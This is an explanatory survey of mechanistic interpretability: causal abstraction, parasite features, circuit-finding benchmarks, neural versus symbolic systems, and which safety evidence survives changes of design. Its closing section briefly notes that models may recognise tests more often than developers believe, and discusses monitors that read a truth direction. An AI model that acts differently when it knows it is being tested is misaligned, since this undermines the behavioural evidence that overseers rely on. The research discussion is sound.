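Philosophers had already debated whether it is too easy for a system to count as implementing a program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite set of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock passes through four different physical states. If we define A as "the rock's first or third state" and B as "its second or fourth", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B.

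Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam's argument fails because his mapping describes only what happened on one occasion. On Chalmers's account, a system implements an automaton only if it would also have matched the automaton in other circumstances. The system must also have parts that correspond to the several parts of the automaton's state, with the same causal relations between them. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run.

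Agreement on tested inputs resembles Bishop's trace, while interchange interventions check what would have happened under other conditions. But these interventions don't solve the problem if the conversion can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it:

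- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same internal state.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets a complicated conversion identify the input from the network's internal state and work out any variable in the algorithm. The third lets it produce a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts after a swap. The conversion therefore carries out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct.

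In experiments, such conversions worked even when the network couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had one internal variable, for whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to versions of the language model Pythia with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest versions learned the task. But non-linear conversions reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size while the weights were still random. After training, the accuracy was lower for the two smallest versions.

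Geiger and colleagues give a much simpler example. A circuit computes the two-pair answer from all four bits in one step, and also computes B1 but never uses it. If we define B2 as "1 if B1 equals the answer, otherwise 0", the circuit converts exactly into the two-step program. But to imitate setting the program's B1 to 1, a tester would have to fix the circuit's unused B1 at 1 and replace the rule for the answer with one that looks only at the last two bits. Geiger and colleagues question whether this circuit should count as implementing the two-step program.

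*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found the same ambiguity in experiments. Several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. The paper suggests that we could settle for explanations that let us predict or control the network, even if they aren't unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement between a network and a program under corresponding interventions doesn't tell us where in the network each variable is represented.

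### Restricting the conversions

The most common restriction is to allow only linear conversions. The 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues partly supports this. On the largest Pythia model, a complicated non-linear conversion was nearly perfect throughout training, while a linear one became more accurate as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end. But the linear conversion was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear conversion may learn part of the task.

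Tests that allow only linear conversions could also miss programs that a network does run. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store symbols non-linearly in order to repeat a sequence. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. But as of 2025, they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

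Another safeguard is to test a conversion on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a conversion on sentences with one set of names, it had low accuracy on sentences with other names. The proof guarantees that a perfect conversion exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples.

A tester could also allow only interventions on parts of the network that represent something. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a part to represent a property: the part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. This restriction may be somewhat circular, since, as they note, what a part represents depends largely on its causal role, which the mapping is supposed to establish.

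Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, a November preprint, show that linear conversions can be misleading too. Imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" from a number held in one direction, −1 for singular and +1 for plural. We add a unit that records the subject's gender, −2 for masculine and +2 for feminine, and has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before. Now suppose that a tester's conversion replaces the two values with their sum and difference:

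| | Number | Gender | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | is |
| The "man" sentence with the sum from the "woman" sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |

The model never uses gender, but swapping the sum changes the verb, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". This happens because the swap connects a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

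Distributed alignment search found parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using a restricted class of linear conversions slightly more flexible than rotations. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024 that relied on a normally dormant direction, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a problem. In the new thought experiment, the model normally uses the direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a program has to pass intervention tests to describe a network's steps, but that passing is not enough.

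### Testing interpretability methods on known programs

Nobody knows for certain which program an ordinary trained network runs, so it is hard to tell whether an interpretability method has found the right one. A compiler such as Tracr produces a network whose program is known, so a method that recovers the wrong components from that network has clearly failed.

Success on compiled networks is harder to interpret, because a method might do well only by relying on their tidy weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural-looking networks to follow known programs. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow programs that Tracr can compile and one follows a simplified circuit for the name-completion task.

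*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which assigns some of the network's components to the program's variables. During training, it replaces the values of a component and its matching variable with the values they take on another input, then penalises any difference between the network's output and the program's. It never swaps the values of unassigned components, so they can still take part in the calculation.

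Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. In the network, one component, assigned to the program, does the whole calculation, and two others add x and −x, which cancel. If the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 2, replacing the assigned component's output with its source value gives 8, which matches the program. But replacing only the output of the component that adds x gives 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, although the answer should still be 5.

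Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also swaps unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main networks until every swap in the validation data had the right effect. Networks trained with the older method often relied on unassigned components. The new ones did not, except that some unassigned components affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set components to 0 instead of swapping in other values. They say this may mean that the known circuits are not entirely accurate, although many researchers consider setting values to 0 unreliable.

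The new networks resemble ordinarily trained networks more closely than Tracr's do. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the weights in one MLP table had nearly the same distribution as in an ordinary network. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a circuit-finding method had marked as unimportant, the new networks also responded more like ordinary ones than Tracr's did.

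### How the methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods that search for a network's circuit. They scored each method by how well it separated the connections in the known circuit from the rest.

| Method | How it finds the circuit | Compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) | Intervenes on connections and keeps those that affect the output | – |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points | No significant difference |
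| Subnetwork probing on connections | Trains a mask that switches connections off | Significantly worse |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Trains a mask that switches whole components off | Significantly worse |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates each connection's effect from a gradient | Significantly worse |

Earlier tests on a few tasks, some compiled with Tracr, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. On the new networks, a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score for subnetwork probing on components about 74% of the time. A method's ranking can therefore depend on the networks used to test it.

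This also applies to InterpBench. Its networks had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until every swap worked, and this may have disadvantaged gradient-based methods. If so, part of ACDC's lead comes from how the benchmark was built, although one gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

Each network is also very small and does only one task, while a language model does many. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, because their networks have too few features for a meaningful test. They argue that a method that fails on these networks will also fail on the most capable language models. A method that works on these networks may still fail on larger models.

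Two other benchmarks, RAVEL and CausalGym, test whether methods can isolate particular features in language models. RAVEL uses facts about named entities, and CausalGym uses linguistic tasks. FIND tests whether a tool can describe a function in words by trying inputs on it. TracrBench, a later collection, supplies RASP programs with known circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained 59 of InterpBench's networks on these programs, but every network in InterpBench still follows only one program.

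### Comparing two networks without naming the program

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so a variant should still run the same algorithm. It then checks whether each network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of vectors are close if linear maps can convert each into the other with little error.

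If the two networks run the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |m − 1|,

where m is the average number of times, out of the two comparisons in each round, that a network is closer to its own variant. If each comparison is like a coin toss, m is 1 and congruity is 1. If the variant is always closer, m is 2 and congruity is 0.

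Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known programs. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result in different ways, and the other two use counting or look for duplicates. One of the sorting programs sorts the list from largest to smallest, adds each number's index, and checks that all the results are equal. On a list of three, 3 1 2 becomes 3 2 1, and adding 0, 1 and 2 gives 3 3 3, so the list passes. But 1 2 2 becomes 2 2 1, and the sums are 2, 3 and 3, so it fails.

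They then used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 networks for each program. The networks had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 entries per position. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so it would be hard to tell from outputs alone which program a network runs. Congruity was high between networks that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between those and the other two programs. A score of 0.43 would result if a network were closer to its own variant in about 79% of comparisons, and 0.01 if it were closer in 99.5%. The scores therefore reflected both the differences between the sorting programs and their broad similarity.

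Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task. Earlier studies that examined the circuits directly had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

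If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one instead. Sun and Toneva's results suggest that Pythia-160M could stand in for Pythia-2.8B on this task. But congruity doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so any mistake researchers made about the small model would carry over to their account of the large one.

It is also unclear how high a score has to be. Sun and Toneva measured a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2's next-word prediction and its labelling of words by part of speech. This is slightly higher than the average for the four sorting programs, although predicting words and labelling them are quite different tasks. The score also depends on what counts as the same algorithm. They proved that any two networks with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent if researchers don't fix the level of detail at which they describe algorithms.

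## Whether neural and symbolic are two kinds or one range

The conversions described so far suggest an argument that "neural" and "symbolic" name the two ends of one range rather than two kinds of system:

1. A compiler can turn a program into the weights of a network that does the same thing.
2. Researchers can turn some trained networks back into programs.
3. Some systems have both neural and symbolic properties.
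4. Therefore no sharp line separates neural systems from symbolic ones.

The conclusion that neural and symbolic systems form one range follows if it means only that some systems are hard to classify. The difference can still matter, just as noon differs from midnight even though no sharp line separates day from night. Converting a system also preserves only what it computes. An ordinary compiler, for example, produces machine code that behaves the same as the source code but is much harder for programmers to read and change. Systems may also differ in several unrelated ways, in which case a single range can't describe them even if intermediate cases exist.

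### How far each claim holds

Compiling works for a wide class of programs. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be converted into an MLP that gives the same answers. The MLP's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. In *Editable XAI* (2026), a user writes a decision tree, and a fixed procedure converts it exactly into a network. The system can also convert a network into a tree, but only approximately.

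Whether a network is "the same" as a decision tree can depend on what we compare. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can approximate this jump with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1. The ramp's slope goes from 0 to 10 and back to 0, a total change of 20. The total is 2,000 for a width of 0.001 and infinite for a true jump. With one input, Kumar's measure of complexity is essentially this total, and Kumar proved that trees have infinite complexity with any number of inputs.

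But a network that only has to make the same decisions can use the score x + 1 and answer "yes" above a cutoff of 1. This score is a straight line, so its slope never changes. Kumar proved that a score of finite complexity can also reproduce every decision of a tree whose "yes" region is a box. Under a mild condition on the data, his scores for a box also come closer on average to the tree's 0s and 1s as a sharpness setting increases. But he describes a trade-off between how close such scores are and how simple they can be.

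Huang and colleagues' pipeline decompiled some small transformers trained on artificial tasks into short programs, but it failed on many others. Far more networks can be decompiled if we accept a program of any length, as the next part shows.

Systems that mix neural and symbolic methods vary in how closely they join the two. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, combines a language model with a separate symbolic deduction engine, so the neural and symbolic parts are still distinct. *Adaptive Neural Trees* (2018) uses a decision tree in which neural networks choose the branch at each step.

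Other designs fit both descriptions at once. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, proved that one class of networks computes exactly the same functions as decision trees. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves a similar match between trees and constrained three-layer networks. These cases support the argument for a range better than AlphaGeometry does, because the same system is both a tree and a network.

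### Every ReLU network is a decision tree

Aytekin (2022) argued in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that any neural network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit either passes its input through (on) or outputs 0 (off). For a given set of on units, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input.

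The tree first tests whether each unit in the first layer is on. The results give a formula for each second-layer unit in terms of the original input, so the tree can test those units next. Each leaf holds a linear function.

Aytekin trained a small network to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. It has two layers of two units each, followed by an output unit, and uses a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.3. Four units with two states each give 16 leaves, but many of these can never occur. For example, if x is below −1.16, it can't also be above 0.32. Removing the impossible paths leaves five:

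| Input x | What the network computes | Example | Network's output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 | −2 | 4.12 | 4 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 | −1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 | 2 | 4.11 | 4 |

The tree makes the network's limits easy to see. The network approximates x² with five straight lines that are not symmetrical around 0, although x² is. At x = 10, far outside the training range, the network would give about 32 instead of 100.

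Larger networks lose this readability, because each extra unit can double the number of leaves. A first layer with 64 units can give up to 2^64 combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Pruning the combinations that no input can produce helps in some cases. If the input is a single number, 64 units can divide the line into at most 65 intervals, but with 64 independent inputs, all 2^64 combinations can occur.

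A smooth function such as the logistic function has no finite set of straight pieces, so Aytekin's method gives it a tree with infinitely many branches, which he concedes may not be useful. His constructions don't cover attention, so they don't turn a transformer into a tree.

Trees become so large because they have to repeat a question in every branch that needs it. Lee and Jaakkola showed that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so 20 units can represent one with about a million. Ordinary programs have the same advantage over trees. A tree that decides whether 20 bits contain an even number of 1s needs 2^20 leaves, because changing any bit changes the answer, so every path must check all 20 bits. A program can do it with a loop of a few lines. The trees are enormous because the notation is inefficient, so their size doesn't show that networks differ in kind from programs.

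### How much shorter a transformer can be

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) compares transformers with standard ways of describing a formal language, including finite automata and linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas describe the order of symbols in a string, for example that every b comes directly after an a.

Transformers can provably be exponentially smaller than LTL formulas and recurrent networks, and doubly exponentially smaller than finite automata. If n is 10, the exponential 2^n is 1,024, while the double exponential 2^(2^n) has more than 300 digits.

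The construction uses attention for lookup. In a simple version, a valid string has to list all the four-bit numbers in order, each followed by a letter and a separator, as in "0000a#0001b#0010a#" and so on up to 1111. At each separator, an attention head finds the previous separator, and the program checks that the number has gone up by 1. It also checks that each letter is allowed to follow the one before it. Using 20 bits instead of four makes the description only slightly longer, but the shortest valid string then contains more than a million numbers.

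In the full proof, the string records the memory of a simple computer after each step, and each memory cell carries a number like those above. A head finds the most recent cell with the same number, which is the same cell one step earlier, and checks that the computer changed it correctly. With n-bit labels there are 2^n cells, enough for the computer to count through 2^(2^n) values before it finishes, so the shortest valid string is at least that long. A finite automaton that accepts at least one string accepts one no longer than about its number of states, so an automaton for this task needs roughly 2^(2^n) states or more.

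Converting any LTL formula into a transformer increases its size at most polynomially, but converting a transformer into an LTL formula can increase its size exponentially.

The proof concerns specially constructed languages and transformers with hard attention, where each head reads from one position. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the size comparison for softmax transformers to future work and say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find such compact transformers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that softmax and rounding both introduce errors, so researchers usually design a hard-attention transformer first, then try to keep the errors small enough that the softmax version produces the same tokens.

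Even if the result extends to ordinary transformers, a large size gap doesn't show that two systems differ in kind. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) notes that nondeterministic automata (which can have several possible next states) can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones (which have only one), although both are symbolic. Bergsträßer and colleagues first write their counting construction as a program in B-RASP, the version of RASP with only true-or-false values, and then convert it into a transformer that is only polynomially larger. The short description therefore comes from the lookup operation, which both programs and networks can use.

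### The cost of checking and explaining

A short description of a system can be hard to analyse, because an analyst may have to work through everything it compresses. For example, we might want to know whether a system accepts any string. If accepting a string stands for taking a forbidden action, the question is whether that action can ever happen. For a deterministic finite automaton, a computer can answer this quickly by following the arrows from the starting state.

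For hard-attention transformers, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two such transformers give the same output on every input is equally hard.

The first problem is just as hard for B-RASP programs, so decompiling a hard-attention transformer into B-RASP wouldn't make the check easier in the worst case. Converting the transformer into an automaton would allow a quick check relative to the automaton's size, but the automaton could be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't hold such large counters, since these may be easier to check.

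Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer questions about individual decisions for three kinds of model that take on-off inputs and give a yes-or-no answer: decision trees whose branches may merge, single threshold units like the AND unit in the first section, and MLPs with ReLU units. In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, and "hard" means that no such algorithm exists if widely held assumptions are correct.

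| Question | Decision tree | Single threshold unit | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer by themselves? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many of the remaining combinations give "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

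A threshold unit with weights 5, 3 and 2 might output "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to at least 5. If all three inputs are on, the first alone guarantees a "yes", because its weight is 5. For any threshold unit, an algorithm can find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer by taking the most important inputs first. But counting all the combinations that give "yes" is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known efficient exact solution.

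Counting the input combinations that lead to "yes" is simple for a decision tree. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a "yes" leaf reached after three questions covers the 2^7 = 128 combinations of the other seven, and an algorithm can add up these counts across all the "yes" leaves. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles an answer is hard, though, even for a tree without merging branches.

A single artificial neuron is easier to explain than a decision tree on one question and harder on another. MLPs do worst overall, but the comparison favours trees because it sets a general kind of network against a restricted kind of symbolic model. An MLP can simulate any logical formula, and counting the inputs that satisfy an arbitrary formula is just as hard as counting for an MLP. The study also measures computational complexity relative to each model's size, so a quick method for trees may not help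 if the tree is exponentially larger than the network it represents.

Barceló and colleagues' measure describes the worst case, and they don't claim that it defines interpretability. A particular network may be much easier to explain. Their other main result is that, under some technical assumptions, finding how few inputs must change to change the output is harder for deeper MLPs than for shallower ones, for example with 36 layers rather than six. By this measure, networks can therefore differ from each other as well as from programs.

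### Symbols in minds and language models

The dispute about neural and symbolic systems is also about the human mind. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this ability by construction, because it applies the same rule to the same parts. A traditional neural network could learn one sentence and still be unable to handle the other, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not viable models of the mind. The transformers that learned SCAN's training commands but failed on new combinations of those commands' parts fit this concern.

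Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, think that newer networks undermine the argument. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that doesn't appear in its training data. Networks also combine familiar parts better after meta-learning, which trains them on many small learning problems. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that gaps remain (for instance, a misspelling can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request unsafely), but they point out that people aren't perfectly systematic either.

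Some researchers use the cognitive scientist David Marr's levels of analysis to reconcile the symbolic and neural views. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses. Grammar and logic may describe the problem, while a network approximates the solution. On this view, "symbolic" and "neural" can both be correct descriptions of the same system because they apply at different levels.

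But the view leaves open how networks work at the algorithmic level. They might implement traditional symbolic systems, or work so differently that symbols play no part in explaining them. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, and say that finding out requires a theory of when one system implements another. Causal abstraction is one such theory, but it doesn't yet settle the question because of the difficulties with unrestricted conversions.

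Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, want to join the two kinds of system. They argue that networks are good at finding patterns in images and other data that people can't fully describe with rules, but their outputs can violate known constraints, and they can do badly on inputs unlike their training data. Explicit rules could help with both problems. One design has a language model translate a question into logical formulas that a symbolic solver then answers.

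Belle and Marcus admit that this is not a complete solution, since a network trained with a rule in its objective may still break the rule. They also leave open whether a language model with a Python interpreter counts as neuro-symbolic in the same way as one with a logic solver. They cite a 2022 study as evidence that language models reason unreliably, but its age makes it weak evidence about current models.

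Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, believe that human thought combines the abilities of symbolic systems and neural networks in the same representations, rather than in two separate machines. A symbolic system can easily build "lockable" from "lock" and "-able", but its information about "lock" doesn't extend to "fasten", because the two symbols are unrelated. A neural network stores "lock" and "fasten" as nearby vectors and processes them similarly, but it may not handle "lockable". To combine both abilities, they want to encode structures of symbols directly in continuous vectors.

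A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose the vector for "un" is (1, 0), the vector for "lock" is (0.8, 0.6), and two more vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), stand for the first and second positions in a word. We multiply each entry of a symbol's vector by each entry of its position's vector, which gives a table of four numbers, and add the tables for the two symbols:

| | First position | Second position |
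|---|---|---|
| First entry | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second entry | 0 | 0.6 |

The second column gives back "lock" exactly, so the structure is intact. If "fasten" is (0.75, 0.66), replacing "lock" with it changes the second column only slightly, so a network would treat the two structures similarly. This encoding is both continuous and exactly symbolic in structure, which is a problem for the idea of one range from neural to symbolic. In a test of repeating five digits, Smolensky and colleagues found that networks with more structure of this kind generalised better.

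*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) argues that language models already mix neural and symbolic processing. Language has both strict rules, such as the subject-verb agreement in "a student is", and vague distinctions, such as the one between "fast" and "swift", so a network trained to predict text benefits from handling both. A unit that uses the logistic function can do either, because it responds gradually to inputs near 0 and acts like a switch for large ones.

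Boleda counts a small part of a network as near-symbolic if it plays a causal role in processing a single linguistic construct. In one translation network, modifying a single unit changed the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados", which refers to political parties. In the language model BERT, one attention head links possessive words to their nouns, such as "its" to "plant" in "its giant Renton, Wash., plant".

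Such specialised parts are a minority in GPT-2 small, where a study Boleda cites found that about 90% of the attention heads do several unrelated jobs. She stresses the other 10% because nothing forced those heads to specialise. She admits that her definition of "near-symbolic" is vague, and quotes a reviewer's objection that nobody has shown these parts to work as symbolic components in a larger sense. She also distinguishes "symbolic" from "interpretable", and doubts that we can make language models understandable by reducing them to symbolic systems.

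### Separate scales

These writers use "symbolic" for different properties, including systematic combination, explicit rules and near-discrete values. Instead of asking where a system falls between neural and symbolic, we can ask about five properties separately:

- **Author:** whether a person wrote the rules, or training or a language model produced them.
- **Values:** whether the system computes with discrete or continuous values.
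- **Program length:** the length of the shortest program that matches both its outputs and its internal steps. Usually we know only the shortest one that someone has found.
- **Modularity:** whether separate parts do separate jobs.
- **Ease of proof:** how hard it is to prove something about every input.

The table places five systems on these scales. The second is one of Bergsträßer and colleagues' programs, which checks the record of a computation. The third is Huang and colleagues' network for copying strings without repeated tokens, and the fourth is the story-writing network that Chawla and Dhiman compiled into Qwen.

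| System | Author | Values | Program length | Modularity | Ease of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr's model for the fraction of "x" tokens | A person, through a compiler | Discrete tokens and positions, continuous fractions | Three lines | High: each variable has its own entries | Easy, up to the maximum input length and within rounding error |
| B-RASP program that checks a computation | A person | Discrete | Short | High: each line makes one check | Can be extremely hard |
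| Transformer that copies strings | Training | Continuous | Four main lines, approximately | High: two heads with different jobs | Easy for the program, unproven for the network |
| Story-writing network | Training | Discrete: its hidden units output 0 or 1 | No short program known | No separate jobs known for its hidden units | Hard, despite exact arithmetic |
| Large language model | Training | Continuous, partly near-discrete | No short program known | Partial | Beyond current methods for most properties |

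The scales differ most clearly on the story-writing network. If "symbolic" means computing with discrete values, the network is more symbolic than Tracr's model, which stores fractions. But training set the network's weights, and nobody knows a readable rule for its predictions. A person wrote the B-RASP program, which is discrete, short and modular, but it may be extremely hard to determine whether the program ever accepts a string.

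Other systems combine the properties differently. Weight-sparse transformers have trained weights and continuous values, but they are more modular than ordinary transformers. Astra's Breakout network has a short program and mostly on-off decisions, but neither a person nor gradient descent produced its weights. Even a capable author may not produce a short program that works well, since Astra's digit-recognition networks were much less accurate than a trained one.

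The properties are still related. A person writing a program has to keep it fairly short and usually divides it into parts. A network trained by gradient descent doesn't need to be short or divided, and gradient descent works best with continuous values. This may be why "neural" and "symbolic" seemed adequate when nearly every system was either a hand-written program or an ordinary trained network. Compiling and decompiling break this pattern because they change some of the properties and leave others alone. Tracr turns a person's program into continuous arithmetic without changing its author or length. If someone then trains the compiled network further, as Towell and Shavlik did with theirs, the author changes too.

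## What safety evidence carries over between designs

Compiling, decompiling and further training each change some properties of a system and keep others. When a developer changes a design, the old safety evidence still applies to the extent that the properties it relied on stay the same.

| Evidence | Example | What it depends on | A change that can destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | A model refused all of 1,000 dangerous requests | The system's outputs | Further training |
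| Proofs | A program never prints a password | The exact program or weights | Changing a single weight |
| Internal findings | One direction in the residual stream tracks whether a statement is true | How the system represents information | Rewriting the network as a program |
| Arguments about learned goals | Training never rewarded the model for cheating | The training process | Training in a different way |

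Safety evidence carries over if the new design keeps the property that the evidence depends on. For example, if a program gives the same outputs as a network on every input, the network's test results also hold for the program. But a monitor that reads a truth direction in the network's residual stream can't work on the program, which has no residual stream. Losing the monitor leaves the developer with less reason to think the program is safe, though it doesn't make the program dangerous.

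Evidence from a behavioural test depends partly on the system acting the same way when nobody is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This assumption would be safer for a short program with no means of recognising a test, so a change of design can also strengthen old evidence.

### A proof about a program, carried to compiled weights

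A proof that a program never prints a password carries over to the compiled network only if the compiler is correct and rounding never changes an output.

To check the rounding, the engineer confirms that the largest possible error in each score is less than half the gap between the best score and the next. If exact arithmetic would give the correct token a score of 1 and every other token 0, an error of at most 0.15 leaves the correct token with at least 0.85 and the others with at most 0.15, so the output can't change. An error of 0.6 could lower the correct token to 0.4 and raise another to 0.6. Sah's arithmetic circuit has a proven bound of this kind in 32-bit arithmetic, but not in the 16-bit format that language models usually run in.

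The engineer can either prove once that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it accepts, or check each compiled network separately. Checking four inputs is enough for the AND unit in the first section, but a network that reads text needs an argument that covers many inputs at once.

A proof about a network compiled with Tracr covers only inputs up to the network's maximum length. Anyone who trains the network further or rounds its weights needs a new argument.

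### Compact proofs about the weights

An argument about the weights themselves doesn't require trust in a compiler, and it can also cover networks produced by ordinary training. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and each was trained from different random starting weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

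Researchers first worked out how one of the networks does the task, then confirmed that the others do it the same way. The last position attends more to larger numbers, and the head copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. For the input 30, 12, 29, 7, the 30 gets about 77% of the attention and the 29 about 23%, so the network outputs 30.

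Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for every transformer of this design, whatever its weights, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is that calculation, run on one network's weights to get a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy.

The simplest calculation runs the network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. Because of how softmax averages, a shorter one can check only simplified inputs, which keep the largest number, the last number and one of the others, repeated to fill the remaining places. If the network is right on every simplified version of an input, it is also right on the original. For 30, 12, 29, 7, the simplified versions include 30, 29, 29, 7 and 30, 12, 12, 7. Still shorter calculations group the small numbers together and use the worst case for each group.

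| Calculation | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check the simplified inputs | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the worst cases | 34.9% | About 2 million |

Understanding the network made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened its guarantee by less than five percentage points. Even shorter proofs guarantee much less because they replace parts of the network with simplified versions that don't quite match. Proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for networks whose weights fit the simplification better.

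A proof's theorem carries over between networks of the same design, but its calculation has to be rerun for each one. Gross and colleagues could therefore reuse their theorem for all 151 networks. They also checked their approach on 604 more networks that read different numbers of inputs. Adding an MLP or layer normalisation would change the design, and the theorem would no longer apply.

A guaranteed accuracy is also an average over all inputs. The network could still fail on up to 4.7% of them, and the guarantee doesn't show which ones, so it is weak evidence that the network never does something dangerous.

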